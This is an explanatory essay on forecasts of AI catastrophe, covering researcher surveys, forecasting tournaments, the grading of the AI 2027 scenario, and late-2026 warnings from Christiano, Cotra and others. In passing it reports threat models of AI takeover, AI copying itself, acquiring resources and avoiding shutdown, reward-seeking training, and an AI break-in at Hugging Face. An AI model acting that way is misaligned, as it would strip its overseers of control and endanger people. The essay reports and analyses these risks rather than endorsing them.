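When AI Impacts asked researchers in 2024 about automating every occupation, their answer was 2098, 56 years later than their answer for every task. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) puts the gap in the 2023 survey at more than 69 years. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. The researchers can't have had a settled view of both questions. The trend towards earlier dates is more informative than any one date because it comes from asking the same question each time.

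### Who chooses to answer

The response rate was 10%, and 51% of those who replied gave a risk of 10% or more. Among everyone invited, the share could be anywhere from about 5% to about 95%, depending on how the others would have answered, though neither extreme is plausible. Grace, who led the surveys, wrote AI Impacts' *FAQ* to answer criticisms of the method, which she thinks have led people to underrate it. But researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues from which AI Impacts took its names.

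Selection can have a much larger effect when people choose to attend an event about AI risk. Before a public event at Harvard, organisers asked the audience a slightly altered version of the AI Impacts question. The median answer was in the 40–60% range, about ten times the median among AI researchers in 2023. The audience answered more than two years later, which may explain part of the difference, but *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* also points to the audience's self-selection.

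People who work on existential risk are a selected group too. In February 2026, 59 attendees of a summit on the subject gave a median estimate of 25% for the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, from any cause. People who think AI is likely to kill everyone have a stronger reason to enter the field than people who think the danger is imaginary, so a high average in this field is partly a result of who enters it.

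### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022 to combine different kinds of expertise. Its 169 participants included 89 superforecasters, people with an excellent record of forecasting near-term events. The other 80 were experts, including specialists in AI, nuclear war and biology. Participants made forecasts alone, discussed them in teams, and then read other teams' arguments.

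The tournament counted humanity as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people remained. The median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause this by 2100, while the median AI expert gave 3%. The median chances of a catastrophe in which AI killed more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period were about 2% among superforecasters and 12% among AI experts. Individual estimates of AI extinction varied far more than the medians. Excluding seven people who answered exactly zero, the lowest 5% of estimates were no more than about one in a million, and the highest 5% were at least 37%.

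Months of discussion barely reduced the difference between the groups. It's also hard to reward people for accurately forecasting extinction, because nobody would be alive to receive the reward if it happened. The organisers partly addressed this by asking participants to predict each other's forecasts, but this rewards people for understanding what others believe, even if those beliefs are wrong.

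### Roots of disagreement

The Institute then ran a smaller study, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), to find out why the two sides remained so far apart. It recruited 11 AI experts who were worried about the technology and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters. They spent several weeks reading and arguing. The central question was the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, a broader category than extinction.

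| Group | Median before | Median after |
|---|---|---|
| Worried participants | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |

Some people in each group may have misunderstood the other group at first, but clearing this up made little difference. The Institute found little evidence that the groups disagreed because they hadn't engaged with each other's arguments, or because they had different expectations about the next few years. Both groups thought AI would probably become very powerful by 2100. They disagreed mainly about what would happen in the longer run, and about how far to trust a theoretical argument about something unprecedented.

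The sceptics thought that the world usually changes slowly and that people adapt as it does, so they wanted strong evidence before accepting that this century would be different. The worried participants thought that creating something more intelligent than humans was dangerous by default, and they wanted strong evidence that it would be safe. Because both groups lacked direct evidence, each stayed close to its original view.

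The participants looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and might change their minds. One of the best was whether METR, then called ARC Evals, or a similar organisation would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The Institute calculated that learning the answer would close only about 5% of the gap on average, or one percentage point out of 20.

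The sceptics' low estimate helps to explain this. If people reason consistently, their present estimate must equal the average of the estimates they expect to hold later. Someone whose estimate is 0.12% can therefore expect at most a 12% chance of seeing evidence that would raise it to 1%, and at most a 0.6% chance of seeing evidence that would raise it to 20%. The worried participants could have expected up to an 80% chance of coming down to the sceptics' level, but they evidently didn't think that anything they could observe by 2030 would reassure them that much.

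The two groups' forecasts were much closer for a longer period. Asked about the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being, and the worried participants gave 40%. This question covered more outcomes, so the figures aren't directly comparable with those for 2100. But they suggest that many of the sceptics weren't confident that AI would turn out well, and mostly doubted that it could go so badly so soon. This is close to the disagreement over gradual and fast takeoff.

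### The 2026 expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a regular panel of AI experts and superforecasters, along with members of the public. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) describes a round between 19 May and 10 June. One question concerned a catastrophe directly caused by AI that kills over a tenth of humanity within five years.

The experts estimated the chance of catastrophe under two scenarios. In the slow-progress scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid-progress scenario, it can match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical work. The median expert put the chance of catastrophe at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100 with slow progress, and at 1%, 5% and 10% for the same years with rapid progress.

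In their written explanations, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk because governments and society have less time to adapt. This supports part of the case for gradual takeoff, though the comparison is more about capability than takeoff speed. AI in 2030 is much more capable in one version than in the other, and the extra capability would be dangerous even if it arrived gradually.

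Turning these figures into one risk estimate requires the probability of rapid progress. An earlier result from the panel can be misread as that probability. The average expert expected 23% of the panel to say in 2030 that the rapid scenario was the closest match to reality. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* records that the Institute changed its report after criticism to make clear that this wasn't a 23% probability. An expert who was sure that exactly 23% of the panel would choose the rapid scenario would give the same answer, while also being sure that most of the panel wouldn't choose it.

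The median expert also gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. Superforecasters gave 70%, and the public 35%. Some panelists thought such events would lead to protective rules before anything killed a tenth of humanity.

Experts and superforecasters both gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the American government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its models Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Institute didn't count the order because the models were already public, but it shows that a government can restrict an AI system quickly.

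These groups answered questions about different events, so a lower number doesn't always mean a more optimistic view:

| Group | Event | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts, 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| AI researchers, 2024 | AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment, no date | 10% |
| Expert panel, 2026, if progress is slow | AI kills over 10% of people by 2100 | 2% |
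| Expert panel, 2026, if progress is rapid | AI kills over 10% of people by 2100 | 10% |

### How forecasters have done so far

Some of the 2022 tournament's short-run questions now have answers, and the participants clearly underestimated AI. Williams notes that superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave 8.6%. AI did so in July 2025. Both groups also gave too low a probability to the scores AI later reached on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading.

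If you had trusted the experts and the superforecasters equally about the pace of AI progress, the Olympiad result should raise your probability for the experts' view from 50% to 79%, because the result was 3.7 times as likely on their view as on the superforecasters'. Other missed forecasts don't justify going much higher, because AI's scores on different tests tend to rise together and several misses may have had the same cause.

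A mistake about mathematics tests doesn't imply an equally large mistake about extinction. Suppose a superforecaster reached an extinction estimate of 0.38% by giving a 50% chance that AI able to kill everyone would exist by 2100, and a 0.76% chance that it would then do so. Becoming certain that such AI will exist would double the estimate to 0.76%, about a quarter of the experts' 3%. Most of the disagreement is about what very capable AI would do, which the Olympiad didn't test.

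Progress that comes sooner than expected can still raise the risk by leaving less time to prepare. The 2026 panel's estimates for 2100 were five times higher with rapid progress than with slow progress. Multiplying the superforecasters' 0.38% by five gives 1.9%. The missed forecasts are therefore a good reason for superforecasters to raise their estimates, but not to adopt a figure like Yudkowsky's. In 2025, the Institute found no clear relationship between participants' short-run accuracy and their long-run risk estimates.

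Worried forecasters have also underestimated progress. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had expected AI to speed up AI research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR's estimate for Anthropic implies a factor of about 1.8.

### Grading *AI 2027*

Daniel Kokotajlo probably has the best-known forecasting record among the pessimists. In 2021 he published a scenario for the years up to 2026, which Williams considers surprisingly accurate so far. In April 2025 Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, published *AI 2027*, a much more detailed scenario in which AI takes over AI research in 2027 and soon becomes superintelligent. In one of its two endings, misaligned AI kills everyone.

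Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explains that by the time of publication, Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion had already moved to 2028, meaning he thought it more likely than not by then. He still considered 2027, the year in the title, the single most likely year. A median can be later than the most likely year. For example, if the chances were 15% before 2027, 25% in 2027, 20% in 2028 and 40% spread over later years, 2027 would be the most likely year, but the cumulative probability wouldn't pass 50% until 2028.

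In early 2026 the AI Futures Project graded the scenario's predictions for 2025. It found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, while most of the less numerical predictions were on schedule. In the comments under the grading, the group admitted that it had overestimated how much AI was speeding up research in early 2025. It had written the scenario before METR published its trial, in which AI slowed programmers down. The group thought that AI was helping about as much by late 2025 as it had originally assumed for the start of the year.

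The group was marking its own work, but the result wasn't flattering, and it had already revised its forecasts before publishing the grades. They have since moved in both directions:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | Kokotajlo's median for an intelligence explosion is 2028 |
| December 2025 | A new model puts full automation of coding about 3–5 years later than the group's earlier models |
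| Early 2026 | Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" moves from late 2029 to mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Forecasts become slightly earlier |
| November 2026 | The group's forecasters all expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 |

The December change comes from AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines an automated coder as AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. A superhuman AI researcher is a more advanced system that can take over all of AI research, so the dates in the table don't all refer to the same event.

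It's reasonable to change a forecast. If you could predict which way forecasters would move, they should have moved already, so revisions in both directions are a better sign than revisions that always go one way. But a forecast that moves by years within a few months can't be precise. Even if the later events in *AI 2027* happen on schedule, the record so far is little evidence of whether the AI will be misaligned or able to seize power, because the dates for those predictions haven't arrived.

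### The revisions of November 2026

The last change in the table followed METR's finding that Anthropic's pace of progress had roughly doubled. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the group's reactions on his blog, thezvi. Kokotajlo wrote, "Unfortunately, it seems like the intelligence explosion will be happening in 2027 after all." Eli Lifland moved his median date for a superhuman AI researcher from about 2030 to 2027. The group calculated that, if METR was right, AI was speeding up research five months earlier than in the scenario. Its members also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028, provided nobody deliberately slowed development.

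Mowshowitz agreed that the dates should move earlier but thought some people had moved them too far. He put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He was puzzled that one report had changed so many minds, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing a similar acceleration for months.

#### Christiano's warning

Paul Christiano's change of tone may matter more, because he had long been the leading advocate of gradual takeoff. He joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September and warned of a catastrophic loss of control "in the very near term". He thought full automation of AI research might be several months to several years away (Mint, *After Anthropic's Jacob Coxon, OpenAI's new safety hire Paul Christiano warns*). Once that happens, he wrote in a statement, six months could bring more progress in algorithms than the nearly ten years since researchers introduced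 the transformer, the design behind today's language models (Raj, *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*).

In *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) said he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". By takeover he meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would be in charge and people could not stop them. He thought many people would probably die in a takeover. He felt the chance of one would be "something like a coin flip" if companies built AI as quickly and easily as they could, but he hoped they would be more careful.

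He also saw a meaningful risk within six to 12 months. Elsewhere, Mother Jones quotes him as giving a "reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster could kill very large numbers of people or a government could be overthrown. Such phrases can cover a wide range of probabilities. The Russian business site Inc. Russia (2026) reports that in September he put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three. He may have raised these figures since, but they suggest he can think a disaster is unlikely in the next year and still find the danger intolerable.

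Christiano has changed his view of how dangerous AI will eventually be less than his view of when it will become dangerous. In 2023 he already put the chance of doom shortly after AI reached human level at close to 50/50. His recent warnings are more alarming mainly because he now thinks AI could reach that level very soon. He attributes much of the danger to training that rewards AI for high scores, and he sees the break-in at Hugging Face as an early version of what a takeover attempt might look like.

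A takeover that soon would be hard to reconcile with gradual takeoff as Christiano defines it. For world output to double over the four years ending in November 2029, after growing about 3% in the first of them, it would have to grow by about 25% a year from now on. A takeover before then would almost certainly come before any four-year doubling. Christiano had always allowed for this, so his warning doesn't mean he has abandoned his whole theory, but people can no longer cite him as a reason to expect plenty of advance notice.

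He told his audience that he had no quantitative model for AI takeover and no reference class for judging whether its probability was 10% or 50%. He said any figure, including his own, was somebody's subjective opinion.

#### Cotra's conditional forecast

Ajeya Cotra of METR became known for a 2020 report that estimated when AI would transform the world. It compared the computing needed to train such an AI with the computing done by brains and by evolution. Her median date was about 2050, and in 2022 she moved it to about 2040. In November, according to Mother Jones, she said that some evidence "naively implies that we would reach extreme superintelligence within a year".

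She used the word "naively" because she was describing what follows if recent trends continue. She was more definite about what would come next. If AI goes through a feedback loop of improving itself, she expects the resulting systems to be able to develop new weapons very quickly and overpower humanity easily. Like Christiano, she wants to act before knowing whether the trend will hold, and she has called for much more and much better evidence.

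### A warning from inside and outside the companies

Critics can say that Kokotajlo, Christiano and Cotra, who have worried about AI for many years, were always likely to interpret new evidence this way. That is harder to say of everyone who signed a joint paper published on 28 September by an AI policy programme at Cambridge University. Stan (2026), in *The window for action may close*, lists more than 20 authors, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark and Microsoft's Eric Horvitz. They wrote in a personal capacity.

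The paper warns that automated AI research could cause an intelligence explosion that compresses years of progress into months or less. Some tentative extrapolations suggest that by mid-2028, AI could do research projects that last months. One developer might then have the equivalent of millions of top human researchers. The paper also warns that society may be unable to adapt, that people could lose control of AI, and that a few people might gain too much power. In the extreme case, it says, humanity could become marginal or extinct.

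*AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* (Olson, 2026) reports that the pioneers consider an explosion far from certain and name several things that could prevent it, including limited computing power, slow training runs and diminishing returns. They are warning people to prepare for a possibility, which is a weaker claim than Kokotajlo's forecast for 2027. They want governments to be able to see how far automation has gone and to pause it if necessary, which people with very different risk estimates can support.

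*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) also found disagreement, in interviews with 25 leading researchers at AI companies and universities, about the risks, the timing and even the possibility of an intelligence explosion. The researchers were chosen for the diversity of their views, so the interviews can't show how common each view is.

### People who remain doubtful

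Williams expects AI's self-improvement to be slower, its abilities more uneven and its effects more gradual than Kokotajlo does, but he rejects sceptics' claims that AI can't do things it plainly can. He admits that he knows of no argument that rules out the faster scenario, so he thinks governments should take it seriously even if they share his doubts that it will happen.

The economics writer Noah Smith objects for a different reason, arguing on his blog Noahpinion that slowing AI progress would do little good if an intelligence explosion is possible. Halving the pace might delay the explosion from 2028 to 2030, or from 2032 to 2037, and he doubts that researchers could solve alignment in the extra time. He also doubts that governments could stop progress altogether.

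Smith's dates show that he and the advocates of a slowdown disagree about how much a few years matter. He treats two to five years as almost nothing, but people with moderate estimates often think a few years with nearly human-level AI could greatly reduce the risk. His argument is also no reason to think the danger is small, since he still expects AI to become superhuman in most fields.

Smith also quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who expects AI to improve at AI research as it did at mathematics, where it went from failing at simple sums to solving famous problems within about three years. Patel estimates that an automated researcher, working ten times as fast as a person and around the clock, would do roughly 50 times as much work each week. Mathematics is easier, however, because an AI can often check a proof immediately, while an automated researcher may have to wait weeks for a training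 run.

### Shared circles and deference

Several of the people whose warnings attracted attention in November know each other well. Mother Jones points out that Cotra and Christiano are married. METR, where Cotra works, began as part of the Alignment Research Center, which Christiano founded. METR has also acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Because friends and colleagues read the same evidence and discuss it with each other, three similar forecasts from them count for less than three from strangers.

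Forecasters whose errors are correlated provide less evidence than the same number of independent forecasters. If n forecasters are equally accurate and the correlation between each pair's errors is ρ, together they are worth n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent forecasters. With a correlation of 0.8, three forecasters are worth about 1.2. The AI Futures Project's forecasts are even less independent of METR's assessment, because the group named it as the biggest single influence on them. Christiano's September warning came before METR published, so it is at least partly independent of METR's assessment.

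The same formula applies to sceptics. Superforecasters learn to start from base rates and to distrust dramatic predictions, which works well when the future resembles the past. If AI breaks with the past, they will tend to make the same mistake, as they did with the Olympiad. With a correlation of 0.5, the 89 superforecasters in the 2022 tournament would provide about as much information as two independent ones.

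In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania doubts that deferring to all the experts at once works for someone with no expertise, because deference makes most sense when experts agree. In the 2024 survey of AI researchers, a quarter put the risk at 1% or less and another quarter put it at 25% or more.

Averaging doesn't solve the problem either. The sceptics in the 2024 study ended at 0.12% and the worried participants at 20%. The ordinary average is about 10%. Many forecasters prefer the geometric mean of the odds, which gives very small probabilities more influence, and here it gives about 1.7%. The choice of method changes the answer nearly sixfold, and the forecasts alone can't settle which method is right.

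Some forecasters may also give low estimates because they expect governments to act. As one commenter on Hanania's post points out, some optimists presumably expect regulation to prevent a disaster, so it makes no sense to cite their optimism as a reason not to regulate. Asking forecasters for two figures, one with strict controls on AI and one without, would show how much of their optimism depends on the controls.
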